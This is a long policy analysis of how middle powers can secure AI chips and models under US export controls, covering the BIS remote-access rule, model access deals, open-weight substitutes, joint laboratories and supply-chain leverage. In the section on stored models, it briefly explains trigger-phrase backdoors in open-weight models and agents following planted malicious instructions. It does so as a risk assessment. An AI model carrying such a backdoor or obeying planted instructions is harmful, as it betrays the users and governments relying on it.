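When the United States tightened its chip controls on China, Chinese companies began renting chips in Southeast Asia. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

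BIS released a rule targeting these rentals on 16 November and published it three days later. The rule applies when the exporter knows about the rental, and it covers Chinese companies as well as those based in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. The limit of roughly 760 H100s is set at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. On Bernstein's figures, one or two Vera Rubin racks would reach it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule had let companies export more than twice this amount without a licence.

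The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. A data centre that starts providing this much compute to Chinese companies needs American permission, even if it bought the chips years earlier for other customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Operators must check who owns their customers, and a licence may also be needed where a customer trains models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that allied countries can still buy American chips. However, data centres in countries such as Canada and Germany must now screen their customers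 to comply with the American rule.

The rule goes further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, and BIS can add more countries to this list. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports each month. A Brazilian ministry that wants its own AI data centre therefore needs Washington's approval, while Amazon can install the same chips in São Paulo without a licence. The rule may well reduce smuggling, but it also steers these countries towards hosting American companies instead of owning compute.

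Malaysia's data centres could lose many of their customers. If Chinese companies leave and the operators can't replace them, other governments might be able to rent good chips there cheaply for a while.

The rule, like the June order, has an uncertain legal basis, partly because BIS used to treat cloud computing as a service outside its rules. BIS had supported the House's bill on remote access, which has not become law, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS can enforce the whole rule without it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now also claims that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. An operator that relied on BIS's earlier advice could face penalties for past business.

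Changes in US chip export rules make long-term investments risky. Washington abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months and had no replacement for another 18. Even the UAE takes 22 months to get a data centre running after approval, so a government can't assume that the rules in force when it signs a contract will still apply when the chips arrive.

### Whether sovereign compute is worth having

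The usual criticism is that a "sovereign" data centre full of American chips is not sovereign. In Japan, for example, Noetra, a state-backed venture to develop AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The racks would cost about $3.5 billion at Bernstein's price estimate. Brookings admires the project but says it would remain exposed to American jurisdiction. Washington could refuse to license replacements or add conditions on how Noetra uses the chips it has, whoever owns the data centre.

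Brookings replies that middle powers should aim for choice and bargaining power, since complete independence is out of reach. Chips a country already has keep working if a foreign cloud company cuts it off. They would have kept a ministry's AI running through the 18-day Anthropic outage, provided the ministry had a suitable open model ready, and could do the same through a trade dispute lasting a year or two. By the time the chips wore out, the dispute might be over, or the country might have found another supplier. Brookings also suggests that countries buy chips together, keep shared stocks, and develop their own chips for running models, which would be easier than matching Nvidia's best chips for training.

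The argument about time is convincing for running models but weak for training them, because a frontier developer that can't buy new chips for two years falls behind. Bargaining power is harder to judge. A government that can wait a year doesn't have to accept the first terms it is offered. Phillips-Robins and colleagues go further and compare hosts of AI compute to the oil producers in OPEC. They think even a single-digit percentage of world capacity could do real harm if the hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline.

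This comparison is too optimistic for most hosts. Oil producers control their oil and can resume sales after an embargo, whereas a host that shut down Microsoft's data centre would be shutting off chips it doesn't own. It would lose the tax revenue at once, and Microsoft would probably build its next data centre elsewhere. The threat is more credible while compute is scarce, because the company could not easily move the work, but even then a host could probably carry it out only once.

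The strongest case is therefore for owning a modest amount of compute, enough to run essential services on an open model. At Epoch AI's price, 10 MW would cost about $440 million, though a small site would probably cost more per megawatt. On Bernstein's figures, a 10 MW site would hold around 2,500 chips. The government could rent or host the rest and accept that it may lose access to some of it in a crisis. Finance ministries may find this easier to approve than a $10 billion programme, but they would have to keep paying for new chips even in years without a crisis.

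## Securing strong models: buying access, keeping a substitute, building one

A government that owns chips still needs a good model to run on them. Buying access to an American model costs least. Keeping a published model ready as a substitute costs more, because the government needs chips and staff to run it. Building a strong model costs far more than either.

### Buying access

A customer can buy access to most models by opening an account. For models unusually good at hacking, the customer also needs the developer's approval and, since June 2026, often the US government's.

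The largest programme of this kind is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. About 50 partners joined in April and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the other countries. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people.

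Countries with no partner in the programme also benefit, because many partners write software used worldwide. If a German company repairs its database software, a hospital in Nairobi is safer once it installs the repair. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. But no foreign company will check the software that a tax office or port wrote for itself. A government that can get only a few places should therefore probably give them to the people who maintain such systems.

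The June order came ten days after the expansion, and foreign customers' access has been uneven ever since.

| Customer | What it had or expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Australian security agencies | A preview of Mythos, about two weeks before the order | Still without it in early July, after Washington had lifted the controls |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos, which Anthropic offered in late May | Received Mythos 5 by 10 September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1 |
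| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests of each Anthropic model before release | No Mythos 5.1 in September; testing new models again in October |
| European Commission | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Had access in early July |

Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reports the Australian case, and Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports the European agency's. ENISA waited partly because Anthropic and the EU spent months arguing over what kind of access it should have. Anthropic predicted in June that other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By that estimate, a wait of more than three months used up at least a quarter of the time ENISA had to prepare.

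The British case is more worrying because AISI could offer some of the best model testing outside the laboratories in return for access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that September was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, although similar American organisations took part. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, then relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

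*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays a Telegraph report that the White House changed its mind in October. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so AISI may still lack access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI was presumably as good at testing in September as in April, so skill can help a government get access but can't guarantee that the access will last.

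Foreign governments also wait behind American agencies for access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that Trump's June executive order on AI asks companies to show their most powerful models to the US government before any other trusted partner. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the administration was dictating by July which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-October, the administration had still not published its rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unknown whether the rules stop laboratories from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign ministry may therefore spend months negotiating with a company that doesn't know what it is allowed to deliver.

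OpenAI offers governments a broader package through its OpenAI for Countries programme. Since May 2025 the programme has offered help with local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs, in coordination with the US government. Chatham House cites nationwide chatbot access in the United Arab Emirates as an example. Such access could speed up adoption considerably, but it does less for security, because an ordinary chatbot is the product Washington is least likely to restrict and a country could most easily replace.

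### What a supplier can promise

A contract protects a customer fairly well against its supplier and poorly against its supplier's government.

| Why access might stop | What the supplier can promise | What the customer still risks |
|---|---|---|
| The company raises prices or retires a model | A fixed price, a long notice period, a minimum life for each version | The company fails or breaks the contract |
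| The company runs short of compute | Reserved capacity | Washington claims the capacity first |
| Someone attacks the data centre | A second site in another region | Both sites go down |
| Washington orders a cut-off | Notice if the law allows it, a refund, return of the customer's data, help with switching | Losing the model |

No contract can require Anthropic to break American law, and most commercial contracts excuse a supplier whose government forbids it to deliver. A port that relied on the company's model to move containers might get a refund, but it would still be unable to move them.

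Help with switching models may be worth more. In June, Anthropic stressed that its other models were not affected, so a customer that had tested its software on one of them could have continued most of its work. Any ministry can require such a test in its contracts at almost no cost, though the test will help only if the next order also leaves other models available.

Washington could also find the next order easier to keep in place. In June American customers lost access too, so they had the same reason to complain as British ones. Greenberg Traurig now advises developers to consider whether they need controls that establish a user's nationality. If the laboratories build them, Washington could cut off foreigners while Americans kept access, and far fewer people with influence in Washington would object.

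A customer might ask the supplier to leave a sealed copy of the model's weights with a third party in the customer's country, to be opened if access stops. Software buyers have made such escrow arrangements for decades in case a supplier goes bankrupt. An escrow arrangement for a frontier model would be hard to get, because the laboratory would worry about theft and the US government could forbid the deposit or order the laboratory not to release the key. An older model would be a more realistic request, since its theft would do less damage, but by the time the laboratory would agree to deposit it, an open-weight model might be nearly as good.

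Any stronger promise has to come from the American government. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them, Information Age reports. An ally could ask him for a written notice period, an exemption for hospitals and power grids, and a named official to call. The United Arab Emirates wants something similar. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, said in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a story carried by Ya Libnan, that trusted partners should help design the controls. Washington could break such an agreement too, but it would have to do so openly, and the notice period would give the ally time to start its substitute.

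### Offering something in return

Forethought thinks middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. It suggests they could offer things in exchange such as sites for data centres, rapid adoption of American AI, and investment.

American orders still apply to a data centre abroad, as the last section explained. Forethought's case for building one is that a laboratory with secure sites in several countries has more bargaining power with its own government. That may be true in a long dispute, but it would not have helped in June, when Anthropic complied within hours. A laboratory whose staff, owners and largest market are American also has a lot to lose by defying Washington.

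When a country adopts a laboratory's model, the laboratory has more foreign revenue to protect. But the country would also suffer more from losing access, and the laboratory's government can cut off access even if the laboratory objects. If South Korean companies bought $5 billion of Claude a year, for example, Anthropic would lobby hard against a ban, but an American official who thought the model dangerous might impose one anyway.

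Investment has the same weakness as a way to secure access, because shareholders cannot vote to ignore an export control. A 1% stake in Anthropic would also cost about $20 billion at the company's reported valuation of about $2 trillion. But if AI replaced office workers and cut a country's tax revenue, shares in the companies that gained would probably rise. Norway or Japan might reasonably buy them as insurance against lost income and treat any promise of access as a bonus.

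A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments plan to work with American AI where they can, and said, "We'll build around what we can't."

### Keeping a substitute

An open-weight model is the simplest substitute when a state lacks access to a closed model. A ministry can store copies of the weights in several places and run them on its own chips, so outsiders cannot read what civil servants type. It can also train the model further on its own documents, which a laboratory may not allow with its best closed model.

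Downloading a substitute model's files is not enough, because software written for Claude may fail with another model that formats its answers differently or makes different mistakes when using tools. A hospital should run its real work on the substitute for a few days a year, with the main model switched off, and measure how long the change takes.

It should also check that the substitute is separate. During the June cut-off, the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its Fugu Ultra stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with Anthropic's best models. An industry analyst quoted in NDTV's *Did The US Get Insecure About the AI Arms Race* said that Fugu was a layer that sends requests to other companies' models. A customer who bought it as a safeguard could lose it whenever Washington restricted those models. The same analyst noted that the figures for Tulongfeng, a Chinese rival, came from its developer.

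#### What a stored model can't do

A stored copy of a model does not improve. In three years it will translate letters as well as it does now, but attackers will have better tools, so a government will need new versions at least for cyber defence. Leicht gives three reasons not to count on getting them. Followers can copy a new technique most easily in its early stages, governments may stop companies from publishing models that matter for security, and newer models use much more computing power for each answer, so a country could have a free model but lack the chips to use it properly.

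Open-weight models can also contain hidden flaws. A developer, or someone who planted text in the training data, could teach a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears and then write insecure code. Researchers can't yet interpret the weights well enough to rule this out, and ordinary tests would miss the flaw unless they happened to include the phrase. So far this has mostly been shown in the laboratory, but weak resistance to attack is easier to demonstrate. In September 2025 the American testing centre CAISI reported that software agents running on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. CAISI is part of a government that wants to discourage Chinese AI, so other countries should repeat such tests themselves.

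Running the model offline stops it from sending data to anyone, and limiting its permissions reduces the damage it can do. Neither helps much if the model gives bad advice that a person then follows. For important work, a ministry can compare the answers of two models from unrelated developers.

Most of the best open models are Chinese, which also creates a political risk. The American government is considering requiring American companies to disclose that they use them, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would have to say so on its website. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. Under sanctions, Canada would still have any copy it had already downloaded, but American cloud companies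 might refuse to run it, and paying for the next version might become illegal. A cautious government would keep both a Chinese model and a weaker one from elsewhere, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which America also can't recall once people have downloaded it.

#### How much weaker the substitute is in cyber work

AISI has estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

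As with METR's tasks, the lag and the doubling time give a rough estimate of what a country would lose by switching to the substitute. With a lag of *L* months and a doubling time of *D* months, the best model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as the substitute can. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that ratio is about 1.8 for a 4-month lag and 2.8 for a 7-month lag. If the best model could do tasks that take a security expert ten hours, the substitute could do tasks that take between 3.6 and 5.5 hours.

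Newer models have done better than the February trend, which widens the gap. The next table repeats the calculation with an illustrative doubling time of three months, which is not an AISI estimate.

| Lag of the substitute | Times shorter, doubling every 4.7 months | Times shorter, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 7 months | 2.8 | 5.0 |

How much this gap matters depends on the attacker. A criminal gang that uses the same free model as the hospital it attacks has no better tools, and the hospital can give its model the source code and network plans. The hospital is more likely to be vulnerable because it takes three weeks to install a patch. Against a state agency with the newest American or Chinese model, the gap could decide the outcome, because a serious break-in often requires linking several flaws in one long operation, and a defender may find each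 flaw but miss how they combine.

If a country loses access to a stronger model, the substitute can therefore replace it well for office work but only partly for cyber defence. Even a partial replacement gives the country more time to negotiate.

### Building one

One historical argument for building a model is that Britain had to show it could build nuclear weapons alone before the United States would resume sharing the technology. Britain had helped the United States develop the atomic bomb, but Congress ended the cooperation with the McMahon Act of 1946. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons technology again in 1958.

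The atomic bomb Britain built in 1952 remained useful after the Americans built a better one. A new AI laboratory would lack that advantage, because frontier models lose much of their value within a year. Leicht thinks the gap in energy, computing power and talent is too large for almost any middle power to close, especially with so little venture capital.

#### What exists now

Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris, whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. It trained Large 3, the predecessor of its current Large 4, on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. When Large 3 came out in December 2025, OpenAI had about 100,000 newer Nvidia chips in Abilene. Mistral also sells computing capacity and hosts other companies' models. Brookings notes that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers, and sees this as a sign of how hard it is for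 one European company to compete alone.

Switzerland's Apertus has a different purpose. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released its weights, training data and code in September 2025. In its developers' tests of general language understanding, the larger version averaged about 67%, level with a Meta model of the same size released 14 months earlier, so Apertus was well behind the frontier when it came out. But other countries can check what went into it, which they can't do with Qwen or DeepSeek. It was also trained on text in over 1,000 languages, so a Swiss canton that wants to summarise letters in Romansh may prefer it to a much more capable model.

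South Korea pays groups of companies to compete with each other. Its science ministry says that Epoch AI's list of notable models gained four that these groups and others developed in the first half of 2026, the same pace as the year before. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations fund Noetra, which plans a model for text, images and other data around fiscal 2028 and one for robots around fiscal 2030.

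In theory, Britain has an unusual shortcut to a strong model. A reader of Forethought's plan pointed out that the government could take over Google DeepMind, which is still a British company. However, the researchers could resign the next day, and they train their models on Google's chips.

#### Proposals for a joint laboratory

No middle power can afford to build frontier models alone, so there are several plans for them to pool their resources. People usually name these plans after an earlier successful project, and one can infer a good deal from the name about who would pay and who would make the decisions.

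"CERN for AI" refers to the physics laboratory near Geneva, where European states share the cost of accelerators and publish the results. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has estimated that an AI version would cost roughly €30–35 billion over three years. "Airbus for AI" refers to the aircraft maker that several European governments supported so that their industries could compete with Boeing. A third model is Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States set up with its allies in 1964. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar discuss it in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

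| | Like CERN | Like Airbus | Like Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | €30–35 billion over three years | Several hundred billion dollars over several years, for Brookings' industrial plan | Mostly American capital; partners buy shares |
| Talent | Researchers on public salaries | Engineers from member companies | The American laboratories' own staff |
| Compute | New sites, with chips from Nvidia | National clusters, starting with Noetra's 27,500 chips | American data centres |
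| Governance | One vote for each member state | A company or consortium that answers for delivery | Votes in proportion to investment; America began with 61% |
| How long the original took | Four years from treaty to first accelerator | 33 years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing | About eight months from agreement to first satellite |

The two costs are not comparable because Brookings includes the cost of power plants, chip factories and refitting industry. Both are small compared with what the leaders spend.

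An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would struggle to recruit. Physicists go to Geneva because no company has a larger accelerator, but AI researchers can find more chips and far higher pay at companies in San Francisco. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Open publication suits physics, but if the laboratory published a model as good at hacking as Mythos, criminals could use it. Keeping the model secret would require the security of a weapons programme.

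The Intelsat model is by far the fastest because the Americans already have the staff and the data centres. It would also give partners a legal share in the project, which customers don't have. But with 61% of the votes, Washington could still do roughly what it did in June. It also has little need for foreign capital, because four companies are ready to spend over $700 billion a year.

#### Pooling effort where control matters most

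Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea stay out of the race to build general-purpose AI and develop AI for machines in places where it matters who controls them, such as hospitals, railways, power grids and ports. A Chinese company could offer a cheaper controller for a water system, but a regulator might reject it regardless of price. American companies are less established in this market than in office software. China is a stronger competitor and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

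The partners would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs and testing, and build their own products on the shared model. Their advantage is data from factories, which rival companies are reluctant to hand over. Federated training partly solves this problem by keeping the raw data in the factory. Each factory trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, which a coordinator combines into a better shared model.

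Brookings proposes giving members access in proportion to their contributions and deciding large allocations by supermajority, so that no single country could block them. It treats Gaia-X as a warning, because the European cloud project produced years of standards work but no product that anyone was responsible for. The Airbus project, by contrast, had a company, a balance sheet and customers who placed binding orders.

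Government orders may be the most practical part of the plan. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 0.5% of that to jointly developed systems, the developers could count on €10 billion of sales a year, as much as the EU's public offer for its gigafactories. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers but allow exceptions for security. The danger is that hospitals would have to buy worse products for years. Brookings would reduce this risk by accepting American or Chinese open models wherever partners can adapt them securely.

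Forethought advises middle powers against frontier development because catching up "seems very hard", and Brookings largely agrees. They disagree more about how much time middle powers have. Forethought describes a scenario in which superintelligence makes the United States so productive that it might account for 99% of the world economy. In that case, a Japanese robot model due in 2030 would probably arrive too late to matter. If progress is slower, or factories take decades to reorganise, 2030 is early enough.

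Forethought's own economic argument gives some support to the pooled plan, even in a fast race. Forethought argues that AI creates value only in combination with factories, skilled people and trusted suppliers, most of which are outside the United States, and it recommends building more factories and robots. A coalition that made its railways and plants ready for AI would have more of these assets, no matter whose model it ended up running. The coalition therefore has reason to spend first on data, machines and testing, which keep their value if the shared model performs poorly, and to pay for large training runs only after governments and companies have signed orders for the work the model is meant to do.

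## Using a place in the chip supply chain as leverage

The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan can't build AI models as good as American ones, but each supplies something that American AI companies can't quickly replace. Chatham House advises countries with suitable industries to specialise until they are indispensable in one part of the supply chain. So far, indispensable suppliers have had less influence over Washington than this advice suggests, mostly because they could not risk a dispute with it.

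### What middle powers control

ASML has the strongest position because no other company sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. It also dominates the market for immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type, where its only competitor is Nikon of Japan. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan explains why an EUV machine is so hard to copy. A laser from the German firm Trumpf hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light. The light bounces through a vacuum off mirrors that only Zeiss, another German firm, can make.

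Analysts at the bank UBS think China will not have a viable alternative to EUV within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. They do expect it to mass-produce immersion DUV machines in two to five years. China reportedly built an EUV prototype in 2025, though ORF Middle East says it isn't yet commercially viable. The United States might need less time than China because it already makes the light source for EUV machines.

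Taiwan's share in the table is an older figure from the Dutch technology site IO+. The shares for memory and photoresist are common industry estimates, and the replacement times in the last three rows are rough guesses.

| Chokepoint | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | A decade or more for China |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | Probably as long as the machines |
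| The most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | Several years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Roughly 80% | Two to three years, if the American firm Micron expanded |
| Advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer | Several Japanese firms | Roughly 90% | One to three years |

Japan also has Tokyo Electron, one of five companies that together hold 80–85% of the market for chipmaking tools. The others are ASML and three American firms. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) points out that the advanced tools of both ASML and Tokyo Electron contain components that only American firms make.

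China has the strongest position in minerals, because it mines over two-thirds of the world's rare earths and has over 90% of the processing capacity, according to Radio Svoboda. Australia and Canada have ore but would need years to build enough processing plants. Energy gives a country even less leverage, because a company that dislikes the terms can build its next data centre elsewhere.

### When a threat works

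A threat to withhold supplies works if the cutoff would hurt the target before it found a substitute, the supplier can bear the cost, and the target believes the supplier would carry out the threat. Dylan adds that the supplier must survive retaliation in other fields, such as finance or defence.

Suppose the target's stocks last until month *s*, it finds a replacement in month *r*, and the supplier has to give up in month *e*. The target then suffers from month *s* until *r* or *e*, whichever comes first. If it would lose *H* a month, and puts the probability that the supplier will act at *p*, it should give in when the concession costs less than

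*p* × *H* × (min(*r*, *e*) − *s*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target's stocks last three months, a replacement takes ten years, and the supplier can hold out for six months. The target suffers for three months, as it would if a replacement took one year. Once replacing the supplier takes longer than the supplier can hold out, a further delay adds no harm, and the harm depends on how long the supplier can hold out after the target's stocks are gone. If each month of shortage costs the target $20 billion, this stop would cost it $60 billion. If the target sees a 5% chance that the supplier will act, its expected loss is $3 billion. A threat of that size might get the supplier a written notice period before the next cut-off of AI models, but it would not get a new trade policy.

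The formula leaves out pride and precedent. A government may refuse even a small concession if it fears that giving in will encourage others to threaten it.

### Three precedents

#### Dutch and Japanese chip controls

After restricting its own toolmakers in October 2022, the United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China certain chipmaking tools. Both agreed in January 2023. The Dutch government issued its rules for ASML's best immersion DUV machines that June, but licensed ASML to keep shipping some of them until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

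Dylan, who interviewed former American and Dutch officials, found that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so this was not the reward for Dutch cooperation that it appears to be. When Washington learned how many machines were going to China, it complained, and The Hague revoked some of the licences. The Americans could also have used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. One official called it a "pistol on the table". They did not use it, mainly because President Biden wanted to work with allies, and partly because they feared that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

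These are recollections, and the Dutch never threatened to withhold anything from the United States. Still, the recollections suggest that the Netherlands depended on American goodwill for its freedom to act, and a later president might not show the same goodwill.

The Netherlands and Japan kept valuable business in China for years by doing only part of what Washington asked, which seems to have worked better than making threats would have. McGuire complained in November 2025 that Dutch and Japanese companies were still servicing tools in China's most advanced factories. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies could not freely sell to.

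The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress from April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls, including a ban on servicing, before Washington could impose its own. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch government has formally rejected the bill. But *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) notes that the government sent a trade delegation to lobby against it and applied no pressure of its own.

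#### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of it, citing economic security. China responded on 4 October by stopping exports of Nexperia's finished chips, about 70% of which had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda suspended production at some factories. China eased the ban in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention after talks, according to Jacobs's *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*.

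China therefore got much of what it wanted in under two months, although Dutch court orders against Wingtech stayed in force. Both halves of the company then began working to operate without each other. The Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant in October. By March 2026 the Chinese unit said it was making small batches of chips on a different wafer size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers*. By September the Chinese unit had gradually rebuilt its supply chain. The Dutch side reportedly planned to move 90% of its sourcing out of China by mid-2026. In November the Dutch side was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, according to Li (2026) in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

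Advanced chips would take far longer to replace than these, but the case shows that a cut-off can start to hurt customers quickly when they hold small stocks. It also shows that even a successful threat gives the other side a reason to stop relying on the supplier.

#### Rare earths

China's rare-earth controls come closest to meeting all the conditions. Its October 2025 rule covered the minerals and any technology in which they made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on critical software exports. Both governments suspended their latest measures within about five weeks. China could hold out because it earns little from rare earths compared with what its customers earn from the products that contain them.

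Beijing has also kept the threat in place by extending the pause for only short periods. In November 2026 it extended its pause on new rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A separate pause on a ban covering gallium, germanium and antimony runs to 27 January. During these pauses, China still requires export licences and bans sales to American military users, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

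Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers diversify. China has used its rare earths as leverage more than once, so the warning is too strong for goods that take years to replace. But customers do leave eventually. American companies hit by the 2018–19 tariffs took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier, and Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief, why firms may not reverse* predicts that many companies will not switch back when restrictions ease.

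### A stop on machines, parts and servicing

If the United States cut the Netherlands off from frontier models, the Dutch government could retaliate by ordering ASML to stop supplying the factories that make American AI chips. TSMC owns most of those factories, so the order would first hurt Taiwan, which had no part in the dispute. The Dutch could spare Taiwan by cutting off only factories in the United States, but this would barely reduce the supply of AI chips.

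Nobody has published a reliable timetable for what would follow. ASML says it meets over 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours from warehouses near its customers, so chipmakers have had little reason to stockpile parts. People familiar with EUV machines said the machines "quickly stop working" without spare parts, but did not say how quickly (Taipei Times, 2024). IO+ reports that yields from DUV machines in China would fall within 12–18 months without servicing. The dates below are estimates based on this evidence. TSMC's engineers already do some of the routine maintenance and might delay the first failures.

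| Time after the stop | What probably fails | What Washington could do |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Deliveries of new machines and ASML's help with repairs; chip production continues | Stop exports of light sources from San Diego |
| Weeks 2–8 | The first EUV machines, as particular parts run out | Raise tariffs; restrict more AI services |
| Months 3–6 | Supplies of new AI chips, since an advanced wafer takes about three months to make | Use ASML's American staff to keep some machines running |
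| Months 6–12 | The opening of new data centres on schedule | Put pressure on defence cooperation |
| Months 12–18 | Yields on DUV machines; new factories that lack equipment | Pay for rivals to ASML |

ASML could speed this up, because it can shut EUV machines down remotely. It has reassured officials that it could do so if China invaded Taiwan. Shutting down a friendly customer's machines would probably persuade every chipmaker to look for another supplier.

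ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, a third of which came from China. If sales to all other customers stopped, it would lose about €1.8 billion in revenue a month. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so smaller Dutch suppliers would soon lay off staff.

American laboratories would keep their existing chips and go on running their models, but they would stop growing. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are making capital investments of about $60 billion a month, and new data centres are useless without chips. China would gain ground, because Huawei already makes its AI chips without EUV machines. This would alarm an American government that believes it is in a race, but it would also make the Dutch look like accomplices of China.

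#### How Washington could retaliate

The quickest US reply would be to stop shipments of light sources from San Diego. ASML then couldn't build new EUV machines for anyone. ASML also makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy and has large sites in Connecticut and San Jose. The US government could take control of these sites, much as the Dutch government did with Nexperia. American engineers might then keep some light sources running, though they couldn't replace a damaged Zeiss mirror.

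The Netherlands also depends on the United States for its defence, and its air force flies American F-35s. No Dutch government is likely to risk that relationship over an outage like the one in June 2026. In the formula, *e* might be only a few months and *p* is close to zero.

The EU could make a stop easier to sustain. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument lets it impose countermeasures such as tariffs on a country that puts economic pressure on a member state, as Innovation Origins describes. But EU law leaves export controls to national governments, and Casteels notes that Washington prefers to deal with them one at a time.

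#### If Japan and South Korea joined

A joint halt to supplies would close some of the ways around a Dutch one. Chipmakers could not turn to Nikon for DUV machines. Cutting off memory would affect data centres much sooner than a lack of repairs would, because every AI processor needs new memory. Factories also can't stockpile much photoresist, because it spoils within months.

An AI chip needs all these inputs, so any one of the three countries could stop production almost as completely as all three together. The main advantage of acting together is that Washington would have to punish three allies at once, though it would probably offer one of them an exemption.

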